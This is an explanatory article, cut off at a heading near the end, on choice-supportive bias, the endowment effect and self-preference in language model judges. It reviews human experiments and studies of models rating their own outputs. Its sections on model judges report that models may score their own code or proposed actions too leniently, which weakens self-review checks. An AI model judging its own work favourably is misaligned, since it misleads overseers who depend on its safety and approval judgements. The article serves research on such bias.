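# Choice-supportive bias, the endowment effect and self-favouring in language models

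## What are these biases, and what can "its own" mean for a language model?

Self-favouring is the tendency to prefer something, or rate it more highly, because it is one's own. Psychologists and economists have studied it in people since at least the 1950s, under different names depending on whether people chose the thing, own it or made it. In the last few years, researchers have reported that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes rate their own answers and work too highly. Some of these researchers use the psychologists' terms for this. Whether those terms fit depends partly on what "own" can mean for software.

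Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe a human case in *Anomalies*. An economist they knew had bought some good Bordeaux years earlier for as little as $10 a bottle. By the time they wrote, a bottle would fetch $200 at auction. He occasionally drank one, but he would neither sell a bottle at $200 nor buy another at that price, so he valued the wine in his cellar differently from the same wine at auction.

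Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran a similar test on language models with a geography quiz. One question asks for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak and offers two options, a) 16.8 and b) 25.3. In their example the model answers b, which is wrong. A second message then lets the model change its answer. In one version of the test the first answer stays in view, and in the other the experimenters overwrite it with "xx". The models switched less often when their first answer was in view, even though the question and options were the same in both versions. As with the wine, the judgement changes with the item's relation to the one judging it, while the item stays the same.

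### Chosen, owned and made

Choice-supportive bias means judging or remembering an option as better, or as more certainly right, because one chose it. In an example from the review *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017), a buyer chooses a house with a hole in the roof over one with a wonderful view, and later remembers the view as part of the house they bought. *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000) had suggested that this distortion may spare people regret but also make it harder to learn from past decisions. Researchers who work on models use the name more loosely. Kumaran and colleagues apply it to a model that becomes more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when the answer is visible to the model. This is a rather different measurement, because it doesn't involve attributing one option's features to another.

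In 1980 Thaler used the name "endowment effect" for the pattern in which people ask much more to give a thing up than they would pay to acquire it. Economists call the lowest price an owner would accept the willingness to accept (WTA), and the highest price a person would pay the willingness to pay (WTP). The wine owner fits the pattern, with a WTA above $200 and a WTP below $200. Kahneman and colleagues explain the gap by loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The owner treats selling a bottle as a loss and buying one as a gain, so he asks more to sell than he would pay to buy. On this explanation, he minds parting with the wine but need not think it any better than a buyer does. In choice-supportive bias, by contrast, the person's opinion of the thing itself has shifted.

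The IKEA effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one made or assembled it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, named it after the Swedish furniture company, whose products usually arrive in pieces. Their example is a standard bureau, which the person who built it tends to overvalue even though the work is hard and solitary and the result is often poor. The builder had no say in the design, so the extra value cannot come from a closer match to the builder's taste. Norton and colleagues attribute it to the labour, provided that the builder finishes the bureau.

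### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. For Claude, a model made by Anthropic, a token averages about three and a half English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. When someone asks it a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. This randomness matters for every experiment on changes of mind, because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions by chance alone. Kumaran and colleagues therefore needed a baseline, which they got from the version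 in which they overwrote the first answer and added no new information.

A model's context is the text available to it when it produces the next token. This includes the response it is writing, as Anthropic's *Context windows* specifies, so the start of an answer helps determine the rest. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a maximum context of a million tokens for the company's current flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Everything a model draws on in its answer comes from either its context or its training.

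It follows that a model keeps no memory of one conversation in the next unless someone supplies it. Products that appear to remember their users do so with written notes: the model writes a note on Tuesday, and on Thursday the software inserts the note at the start of a new conversation. Continuity within a single conversation is also less than it seems. Programmers who build on Claude send it messages through an application programming interface (API), and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells them to send the full history of the conversation every time. (A newer option stores the history for a few minutes and spares them the repetition.)

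That history consists of user turns, which hold what the person or program wrote, and assistant turns, or model turns, which hold the model's replies. Unlike a person, who remembers giving an answer, the model has only this transcript. Programmers can also write what Anthropic's guide calls "synthetic assistant messages", replies that the model never gave but continues from. Kumaran and colleagues used this method to insert "My answer is xx" as the model's reply. A researcher can also copy an answer from a model turn into the user turn of a new conversation, so that the model judges it with no record of who produced it.

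Researchers can also get a reading of a model's confidence without asking for one. In a multiple-choice question a single token, a or b, is the whole answer, so the probability of that token can stand for the model's confidence in the option. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that such probabilities are often calibrated, which means that of the answers with 70 per cent confidence about 70 per cent are right. Free text is harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Kumaran and colleagues computed confidence from the model's raw scores for the options, called logits, with this formula:

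$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the raw score for option $i$, and the researchers choose $\tau$ so that confidence matches actual accuracy as closely as possible. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the unadjusted probability, and larger values bring the options' probabilities closer together. For Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, the best value was 3.3. If the score for b exceeds the score for a by 3.3, this adjustment lowers the confidence in b from 96 per cent to 73 per cent.

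The need for an adjustment of that size suggests that the raw probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) describes them as often unreliable and clustered near certainty, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that later stages of training worsen the calibration that the first stage produces. Researchers can instead ask the model to state its confidence in words. Some studies in that review found stated confidence more accurate than the probabilities for models trained to follow instructions, and some found that it was also too high. For studying self-favouring, the difference in confidence between two conditions matters more than its absolute level, but a value of $\tau$ that suits a model's first answers may not suit its second ones.

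Reading a model's probabilities leaves nothing in its context, so Kumaran and colleagues could measure a model's first judgement and then question it again without that judgement in view. A human participant who rates their confidence on a questionnaire will remember both the answer and the rating when asked the question again.

### Models as judges

Much of the interest in self-favouring comes from developers' use of language models to mark the work of language models. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, trace this practice to the weakness of older automatic measures, many of which matched an answer against a reference text and so coped badly with open-ended questions. A model that scores or compares answers is a model judge, which researchers usually call "LLM-as-a-judge". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge as taking one or more items and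 some instructions, and returning a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. Developers use judges to compare models, to label and filter data, and to check the actions of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or an email account. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) treats the reliability of these judges as the central problem of the field.

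Language models often judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) give the examples of coding agents that review their own code changes for approval and assistants that decide whether an action they have just proposed is safe. The paper compares the risk to choice-supportive bias in human decision makers. If a model judges its own work too leniently, the check is weakest where people rely on it to block a mistake.

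Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others. A high mark for its own work is weak evidence of bias, since a strong model may have written the best answer. Researchers therefore have to compare work of equal quality, or keep the item the same and change only what makes it the model's "own", which requires them to define that term.

### Four senses of "its own"

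At least four different facts can make an item a model's own.

The item may appear in the model's earlier turn, which implies that the model wrote it without saying so. Khullar and colleagues test this by placing a fixed piece of code or a proposed action either in an earlier assistant turn or in a user turn of a new conversation, then asking the model for the same rating in both cases. Programmers can write the assistant turns themselves, so the item may actually come from the model, a rival model or a person.

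The prompt may also include an authorship label, which is a statement of who produced the item. Judging without one is called blind evaluation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". They attached both labels to things the judge had selected and to things other models had selected, so half of the labels were false. They left out brand names because a judge that gives higher scores to anything labelled "Claude" may be responding to Claude's reputation rather than favouring itself.

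A third kind of ownership depends on the wording. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model, and it is low when the model would have assigned high probability to each token in turn. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model built it from tokens to which it gave high probability. This kind of ownership is a matter of degree, and text from another source can have it too. It remains even in a fresh context with every label removed. Self-preference therefore has two possible explanations, which Chae and colleagues summarise from earlier work: the judge may favour familiar-sounding text whoever wrote it, or it may recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. To avoid this ambiguity, they had models select 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences. Every judge then saw the same phrasing, so only the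 selection could reveal its author. A simple classifier could still identify the author about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

Lastly, an item may concern the model's name or its maker, even if the model had no part in producing the item. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) studied how models treat their own names, their makers and their makers' chief executives. Some models have no reliable information about which model they are when accessed through an API. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both readily answered Claude 2.0. The researchers could therefore assign a model a true or false identity with one line in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

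Who really produced an item is separate from how the item is presented. A model has no private memory of its work, so real authorship can affect its judgement only through the context, such as the turn, the label, the wording or reasoning left in the transcript. Khullar and colleagues vary authorship and presentation independently. They call an evaluation "on-policy" when the model has just generated the item and "off-policy" when the item comes from elsewhere. They report a stronger bias on-policy, which they attribute to models recognising their own answers in some way.

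In people, the different senses of "own" occur together. The wine owner picked his bottles, remembers buying them, keeps them in his cellar, calls them "mine" and presumably likes how they taste. Psychologists can separate a few of these. Lind and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen, even when they had chosen the other one. But nobody can delete the owner's memory of the purchase and ask him again for a price, or temporarily convince him that he is someone else. An experimenter can do the equivalent to a model by editing a few lines of text.

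Such edits can help test whether models have a real counterpart to any of the human biases. A model that gives its own work high marks has one only if the marks rise because the work is its own. Even if a model's selling price for a mug resembles a human's, loss aversion or the wish to avoid regret may not explain it, because the model gives nothing up when it names the price. Remedies that work for people may also work differently for models. Hiding an author's name is an old precaution among human reviewers, but a model judge may still favour wording close to its own when the name is gone. However, a developer can remove a model's record of having written something by starting a new conversation, which is not possible with a human reviewer.

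## Does choosing something make people value it more?

Psychologists have tested whether making a choice changes what people remember about their options and how highly they rate them afterwards. The memory experiments are easier to interpret because the experimenters wrote the descriptions of the options and can check every memory against them.

### Memory for chosen options

Mather and colleagues gave students written descriptions of two job candidates, two blind dates or two possible roommates, each with good and bad features. One roommate was good at resolving conflicts but often got drunk enough at parties to pass out. The students chose one of the two and spent 5 to 45 minutes on something unrelated. They then saw a list of features, including a few new ones, and had to say whether each belonged to the first person, the second or neither.

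The researchers measured how far a student's answers favoured option A with this sum:

$$(P_A + N_B) - (N_A + P_B)$$

Here $P_A$ is the proportion of positive features that the student attributed to A, $N_B$ is the proportion of negative features attributed to B, and so on. The researchers converted the sums to standard deviations from the average for that pair of options, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. A positive score therefore means that a student's memory favoured the option they had chosen, and the average would be zero if choices and memories were unrelated. The average was 0.22 for the job candidates and the blind dates, and 0.35 and 0.44 in two groups who chose between roommates. Another 207 students chose by crossing out the roommate they did not want, and their average was 0.28.

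Most of the bias concerned good features. For the job candidates, the bias score was 0.26 on positive features and 0.07 on negative ones. In three of the five groups, the bias also extended to features that had appeared in neither description. People may pay more attention to the good points of the option they are about to choose, but that cannot explain a bias about features they never saw.

Mather and colleagues think that people fill gaps in memory by inference. Someone who remembers that one of the roommates they chose between was rarely in a bad mood, but not which one, may assume it was the one they picked. People can make this inference without strong emotion, and the choices in these experiments were hypothetical. But the researchers expect the bias to be worse when people want to have chosen well.

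If people infer an option's features from whether they think they chose it, a mistaken belief about the choice should bias their memory as much as a correct one. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, first tested this by waiting for people to forget. Eighty students made five choices, and two days later 50 of them were wrong about at least one. Their memories favoured the option they wrongly believed they had chosen, with a score of 0.56, compared with 0.28 for correctly remembered choices, though the difference was not significant. However, students' memories of the features could also have shaped their beliefs about what they chose. A student who clearly remembers the faults of one apartment may conclude that they rejected it.

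In a second experiment, Henkel and Mather therefore controlled which option students believed they had chosen. A week after the students made their choices, the researchers gave them memory tests with one option in each pair circled and told them it was the one they had picked. This was false for two of the four pairs. The students' memories favoured the circled option by 0.47 when the reminder was true and by 0.50 when it was false. The students also reported more vivid memories of features that made the circled option look better, even among features they had never seen.

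These scores come from 48 of the 61 students. Henkel and Mather left out anyone who doubted a false reminder or could not give reasons for the choice it described, so the result applies to people who believed the reminders and gave reasons for choices they had not made.

People may favour an option in memory without thinking that they chose it. In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel assigned options to some of their participants. These participants' memories favoured the assigned option when they believed that the experimenters had matched it to their personality, but not when they believed that it was assigned at random. According to Lind and colleagues, the bias in the matched group did not differ significantly from the bias in people who chose freely. This suggests that the bias depends on people believing that they have the better option, which they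 can believe because they chose it or because someone else advised it.

All of these experiments concern misattribution, the error of the house buyer who remembered the other house's view. Lind and colleagues use the same buyer to illustrate three other ways memory can favour a choice. Fact distortion is remembering a house 1 km from work as 500 metres away, false memory is remembering good insulation that nobody mentioned, and selective forgetting is remembering the short journey to work but forgetting the leaking roof. They judge the evidence for misattribution solid, but only in recognition tests, where people see a feature and say where it belongs. The evidence for the other three is considerably weaker. Few researchers have used free recall, which is closer to what people do when they think back on a purchase. Depping and Freund did use it and found no bias towards the chosen option.

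### Brehm's free-choice experiment

Someone can remember a house too favourably without liking it more than when they chose it. To test whether choosing changes how much people like something, psychologists mostly use the free-choice experiment, in which people rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them all again.

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) introduced the method to test Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger held that people find it unpleasant when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and that they ease the conflict by changing the beliefs. On this theory, every hard choice creates some conflict, because the rejected item has attractions and the chosen one has faults. People should then come to like the chosen item more and the rejected item less, which reduces the conflict.

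Brehm recruited 225 women studying at the University of Minnesota for what he described as consumer research. Each woman inspected eight products worth about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, and rated them on a scale from 1 to 8. She could then choose one of two products as payment. Brehm pretended to read the pair off a schedule, but he had selected it from her ratings. He gave some women a hard choice between products with similar ratings, on average 6.19 and 5.23, and others an easy choice between products rated two or three points apart. He put the chosen product in its box, tied it with string and placed it with the woman's belongings so that she would believe it was hers. She then rated all the products again while they were out of sight.

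The usual measure of the result is the spread, which is the rise in the rating of the chosen item plus the fall in the rating of the rejected one:

$$\text{spread} = (c_2 - c_1) + (r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the first and second ratings of the chosen item, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are those of the rejected item. After a hard choice, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.26 and the rejected product's fell by 0.66, a spread of 0.92. After an easy choice the spread was 0.62, which was not significantly smaller. Before rating the products again, other women read invented research reports on the two they had chosen between. Their spread was 0.79 after a hard choice and 0.11 after an easy one, a significant difference.

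Brehm also gave 30 women a product without offering them a choice, to test whether ownership alone would raise its rating. After he corrected for the tendency of high ratings to fall when people rate a product again, the change was 0.00. He concluded that choosing had caused the effect. The result also fits the loss-aversion account of the endowment effect, which doesn't require owners to change their opinion of what they own.

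Brehm left out another 48 women who had chosen the product they had rated lower. He checked that excluding them could not explain his main results, but the practice turned out to matter a good deal.

### What a choice reveals

Psychologists repeated the experiment for half a century and kept finding that ratings of the chosen and rejected items spread apart after the choice. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this spread would appear even if nobody's liking had changed. People hurry or overlook things when they rate items, so a rating is an imperfect measure of liking. The choice is a second measure of the same liking, and it can pick up an existing preference that the first rating missed. That preference is likely to show in the second rating too.

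Suppose that someone rates two posters at 60 out of 100, although their true liking is 64 for one and 56 for the other. When they have to choose, they pick the better poster 80 per cent of the time. They then rate both again, and this time the ratings match their true liking on average. In 80 per cent of cases the chosen poster comes out 8 points ahead, and in 20 per cent it comes out 8 points behind. The average gap between the chosen poster and the rejected one is

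$$0.8 \times 8 - 0.2 \times 8 = 4.8$$

The first ratings were equal, so the experimenter records a spread of 4.8 points even though the person's tastes haven't changed. If the person had chosen by tossing a coin, the same calculation would give 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. The spread comes entirely from the information the choice gives about which item the person already preferred.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment that Egan, Santos and Bloom ran with four-year-olds (and with capuchin monkeys). Each child chose between two of three stickers that they had seemed to like equally, say A over B, and then chose between B and C. Children took the rejected sticker B 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when the experimenter had simply given them A. The researchers had expected 50 per cent if choosing made no difference. But a child who likes the stickers even slightly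 unequally ranks them in one of six orders, and choosing A over B leaves three of these: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of the three, so a child whose tastes never changed would take B about a third of the time, which is close to the 37 per cent observed.

Brehm's kind of control group does not solve the problem. Its members never choose between the two items, so the experimenter cannot know which members would have picked the lower-rated one. Researchers who follow Brehm drop people who pick that item from the group that chooses, but similar people stay in the control group. The second ratings of the dropped people would probably have narrowed the gap. Hard choices may also produce more spread for the same reason, because nearly everyone picks the favourite in an easy choice, so the choice adds little information to the first rating.

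Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. It assumes that ratings reflect liking imperfectly and that choices partly reflect it too. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although a restricted version holds. One step in the proof assumes that the gap between two items' ratings will, on average, be the same the second time. But when an experimenter selects two items because their first ratings differ, part of that difference is usually luck, so the second ratings tend to be closer together. The poster example does not depend on this step, because its first ratings are equal.

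Chen and Risen also ran an experiment to support their proof. They asked 80 students at the University of Chicago to rank 15 postcard-sized art prints twice. Half of the students chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before the second ranking, as in the usual design, and the other half chose after it. The second group did not know that a choice was coming, so they could not be justifying it when they ranked the prints again. The spread was 2.20 places for those who chose first and 1.75 for those who chose later, a difference well within chance. Chen and Risen then analysed the same data in Brehm's way, dropping the students who chose their 9th print before the second ranking but keeping everyone in the other group. This produced a significant effect (p = 0.046), which the fair comparison had not found.

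That experiment may have created too little dissonance to have an effect. The students made 12 choices and would receive only one of the prints, so they had little reason to justify any particular choice. In a second study, 100 students knew that they would get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who had chosen and 0.94 for those who had not (p = 0.06). About half of the spread therefore existed before the choice, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

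Tests of self-preference in model judges have the same problem as free-choice experiments. Experiments in which people argue for a view they do not hold mostly avoid it, because everyone agrees to argue, so we can't use their agreement to infer which view each person held.

### Choices that cannot reveal a preference

Izuma and colleagues accepted that Chen and Risen had cast doubt on whether the effect existed, and repeated the experiment with brain imaging and a control for what choices reveal about existing preferences. They still found that choosing changed people's reported liking, along with activity in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2011).

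Another reply was to separate the choice from the person's tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences*, describe how Sharot and colleagues did this in 2010 with what they called blind choice. Participants rated holiday destinations, then believed they were choosing between two of them shown subliminally. A computer actually picked one at random. The selection therefore revealed nothing about participants' tastes, yet they afterwards gave a higher rating to the destination they believed they had chosen. Henkel and Mather's false reminders work in much the same way. If real tastes had produced their result, students' memories should have favoured the option they had actually picked, not the circled one.

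In choice blindness experiments, the person does choose, but the experimenter then reverses the outcome. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only that face had.

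This result alone shows that people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make, which is different from liking the thing more. The same group later asked people to choose between the pairs again. After a swap, people more often picked the face they had originally rejected. An existing preference cannot easily explain the change, because they had preferred the other face at first. But they had also spent time looking at the rejected face and thinking of reasons in its favour, which may have raised their opinion of it regardless of what they believed they had chosen.

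Alós-Ferrer and Granic also doubt this evidence because the experimenters deceived their participants, the choices were hypothetical, and the options were vague. People who know a holiday destination only by its name may have no settled opinion of it, so almost anything could shift their rating.

### How large is the effect?

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that used a method to remove the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so choosing moved people's ratings by four-tenths of the usual variation between people. Enisman and colleagues found no sign that researchers had produced this average by publishing only their successes. Alós-Ferrer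 and Granic cite a lower average of 0.26 from earlier work by Izuma and Murayama.

Given these averages, Chen and Risen's own results seem weaker evidence against the effect itself. The means and standard deviations they report for their second study give a d of about 0.38, almost the same as the later average. With 50 people in each group, a study has only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. Their first study, where the students might not receive what they chose, gives a d of about 0.15.

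The effect does not seem to require language or much experience of making decisions. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* describes seven experiments with 189 infants too young to speak. Choosing changed the infants' preferences, and their earlier preferences did not explain the change.

The effect did not appear, however, when Alós-Ferrer and Granic looked for it with real money. They fixed their analysis in advance and offered people in Britain choices between simple lotteries. One lottery offered a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and paid £1.50 otherwise. Half of the participants first saw it beside a plainly worse lottery, such as one with a 27 per cent chance of the same prize, and chose it. The other half saw it beside a plainly better lottery and rejected it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic could therefore decide at random who would choose the lottery and who would reject it, without deceiving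 anyone. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as one with a 38 per cent chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise.

Over eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. Some pairs were easy, with about nine people in ten preferring the original lottery, which left little room for an effect. But even in the four harder pairs, the groups differed by at most three percentage points. Alós-Ferrer and Granic analysed 586 people, after excluding everyone who took a plainly worse lottery even once. They had planned for 650, which would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.2, so they would very likely have detected an effect as large as 0.40.

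This is good evidence that merely picking something does not make people want it more, but weaker evidence against the effect Brehm was looking for. When one lottery is plainly better, the person gives up nothing by choosing it and has nothing to justify, so dissonance theory does not predict a change. Lotteries also have stated prizes and probabilities, which leave less room for a change of opinion than a face or a painting does. And the participants made a second choice, whereas Brehm's gave a second rating, so the effect may appear only in what people say they prefer. Alós-Ferrer and Granic limit their conclusion to decisions about risk.

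The effect is probably real for hard choices between things that people judge by taste, with a size between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. At a d of 0.40, a random person from a group that has chosen will show a larger spread (the rise of the chosen item plus the fall of the rejected one) than a random person from a control group about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In Chen and Risen's second study, the effect was one extra place of spread in a ranking of 15 prints.

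## Why do owners and makers ask for more than buyers will pay?

The women to whom Brehm gave a product did not rate it more highly afterwards, but they would probably have asked more to sell it back than other women would have paid for it. Economists have reported this gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) since the 1970s. *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize in economics, cites a meta-analysis of 337 estimates from 76 studies that put the average WTA at 3.28 times the WTP. The ratio was highest for things people don't normally buy, such as public goods, and lowest for goods with a well-known price. Researchers mostly agree that the gap is common but disagree about its cause.

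### Surveys, exchanges and markets

Thaler's evidence in 1980 came mainly from survey questions. In one, people imagined that they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having caught a disease that kills quickly and painlessly, and stated the most they would pay for a cure. In another, they stated the least they would accept to take the same risk as research volunteers. A typical answer was $200 for the cure and $10,000 for volunteering. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. The questions were also hypothetical, so nobody actually paid or received anything.

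*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports a test with real goods and no prices. Knetsch gave 76 students a coffee mug each, had them fill in a questionnaire, and then offered them a large bar of Swiss chocolate in exchange. They only had to hold up a piece of paper marked "trade" to accept, but 89 per cent kept the mug. Another 87 students received the chocolate first, and 90 per cent of them kept it. Among 55 students who were given a choice between the two, 56 per cent took the mug.

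Knetsch also gave 41 students two small chocolate bars and asked for the fewest dollars they would take for them, and gave 39 others two dollars and asked for the fewest bars they would take instead. On average, the students who started with chocolate valued a bar at $1.83, while those who started with money valued it at $0.90. Students who barely cared which item they had might have kept the first one out of inertia, but that would not produce a difference this large.

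The gap persisted when students traded repeatedly for real money, although some economists had expected it to disappear under those conditions. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a mug to every second student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. They then ran four markets, in which each student marked on a list of prices whether they would trade at each one. Because the mugs went to students regardless of who liked them most, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. Only about two did in each market, and the number did not rise with practice. The median seller asked for more than twice what the median buyer offered.

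The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a different stated value for each student. In those markets, the number of trades matched the prediction. Across four such experiments, students made 91 per cent of the predicted trades in tokens but only 31 per cent in goods. Trading costs or a confusing form should have reduced trade in tokens as well as goods.

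Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler then added a third group to find out whether owners were reluctant to sell or buyers were reluctant to pay. The members of this group, the choosers, owned no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. A chooser and a seller face the same outcomes, since both go home with either a mug or money. The median prices were:

| Participants | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
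|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia, with price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

The choosers' prices were much closer to the buyers' than to the owners', so most of the gap came from the owners. The gift of a mug made the owners richer, but that can't explain why they asked for more, because the choosers received a gift of the same kind.

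### The loss-aversion calculation

Suppose that a mug is worth $4 to someone and that losses count double. An owner who sells it loses $4 of value, which feels like $8, so the owner asks for $8. A chooser loses nothing and will take any sum above $4 instead of the mug. A buyer who does not feel the payment as a loss also offers $4. A buyer who does feel it as a loss offers only $2, because paying $2 feels as bad as gaining a $4 mug feels good. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, give general formulas for the case in which both sides feel a loss. If the value of money rises in proportion to its amount, these reduce to

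$$\text{WTA} = \lambda G \qquad\qquad \text{WTP} = \frac{G}{\lambda}$$

Here $G$ is the mug's value in dollars and $\lambda$ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain, which is 2 in the example.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that buyers in these experiments did not treat the money they spent as a loss. At Simon Fraser University, choosers' and buyers' prices differed by only 25 cents, which fits this explanation well. At the University of British Columbia, however, buyers offered $1.50 less than choosers, so they may have felt the payment partly as a loss.

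A value of about 2 for $\lambda$ fits the sellers' prices, but those prices are also what the theory has to explain, so a better test is to measure a person's loss aversion separately and see whether it predicts the gap between their buying and selling prices. Chapman and colleagues did this in surveys of 4,000 adults chosen to represent the US population. Each person stated a buying and a selling price for two lottery tickets and answered questions about gambles, such as how large a loss they would accept on a coin toss that could win them a fixed sum. Someone for whom losses count double would risk at most $5 for an even chance of winning $10.

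Participants asked for more when selling than they offered when buying. But the size of this gap was not related to their loss aversion on any of three measures, even after the researchers corrected for careless or inconsistent answers. A person's selling price also gave almost no information about their buying price.

Chapman and colleagues think a theory called cautious utility fits these results better. On this theory, people are unsure how much something is worth to them and try to avoid a mistake. Someone who thinks a mug is worth between $3 and $6 will not sell it for less than $6 or buy it for more than $3. The price gap would then come from doubt about the mug's value, so it need not be larger in people who dislike losing a gamble.

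Some researchers have found the relationship between loss aversion and the gap that Chapman and colleagues did not. Dean and Ortoleva found it in a selective student sample, and Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann found it in Germany with a physical object. Chapman and colleagues saw some sign of it among the 5 to 10 per cent of their sample who scored highest on a measure of IQ, which might explain Dean and Ortoleva's result. But Fehr and Kübler found no relationship in a representative German sample. Loss aversion may therefore explain part of the gap among the university students who take part in most laboratory experiments, but little of it among people in general. People could also mind losing a mug much more than losing money, and a test with lottery tickets cannot detect this.

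### Confusion and bargaining habits

When people haggle, sellers gain by overstating their lowest price and buyers gain by understating their highest. Researchers therefore often draw the price at random after participants have stated their limits, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. Suppose an owner values a mug at $4 but says $6. If the experimenter draws $5, the owner keeps the mug instead of selling it for $1 more than it is worth to them. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explained to 59 students that the price would be random, the median seller still asked for $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. But people who are used to haggling may exaggerate even when it costs them money.

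Plott and Zeiler (2005) argued in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect"* that misconceptions of this kind cause the whole gap. They gave participants substantial training in buying and selling before asking them for a price, and found no significant gap for mugs.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the procedure and also found no gap for mugs. However, they found one for lotteries, and unpublished data from the original study showed one too. In a reply, Plott and Zeiler (2011) maintained that experimenters could make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear by controlling for misconceptions. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate even the absence of a gap for mugs.

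Misunderstanding probably widens the gap in some experiments, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Before his test with chocolate and dollars, Knetsch checked each group with a practice question and stopped if more than a quarter of its members answered wrongly. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also had 35 pairs of students bargain face to face, which requires no unfamiliar procedure. In 29 pairs, one student sold the other a ticket that was worth $3 to the seller and $5 to the buyer. The same pairs then bargained over a chocolate bar, and only 7 bars changed hands, compared with the 17 or 18 expected by chance. Besides correcting mistakes, training may lead people to see a mug as merchandise, much as professional traders seem to.

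People might also understand the procedure and still treat selling and buying as different tasks, naming a high price when they sell and a low one when they buy. Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020), in *The Endowment Effect*, tested this with a third group, whose members were told that a pen was theirs, used it for a dull task, and then stated how much they would pay to keep it. On average, they would pay about as much as people without a pen would pay for one, and much less than owners asked for when selling.

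Loss aversion does not easily explain this. In the earlier example, if neither the owner nor the buyer feels a payment as a loss, the owner should pay up to $8 to keep the $4 mug and the buyer should offer $4. If both feel it as a loss, the owner should pay $4 and the buyer $2. Either way, people should pay twice as much to keep a thing as to acquire it. Smitizsky and colleagues found no evidence of loss aversion in this setting and some support for pricing strategy.

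One objection is that people who learn they must pay for a pen may stop thinking of it as theirs. Strategic overpricing also cannot explain why most of Knetsch's students kept whichever item they received first, since they did not name a price.

### Avoiding a bad deal

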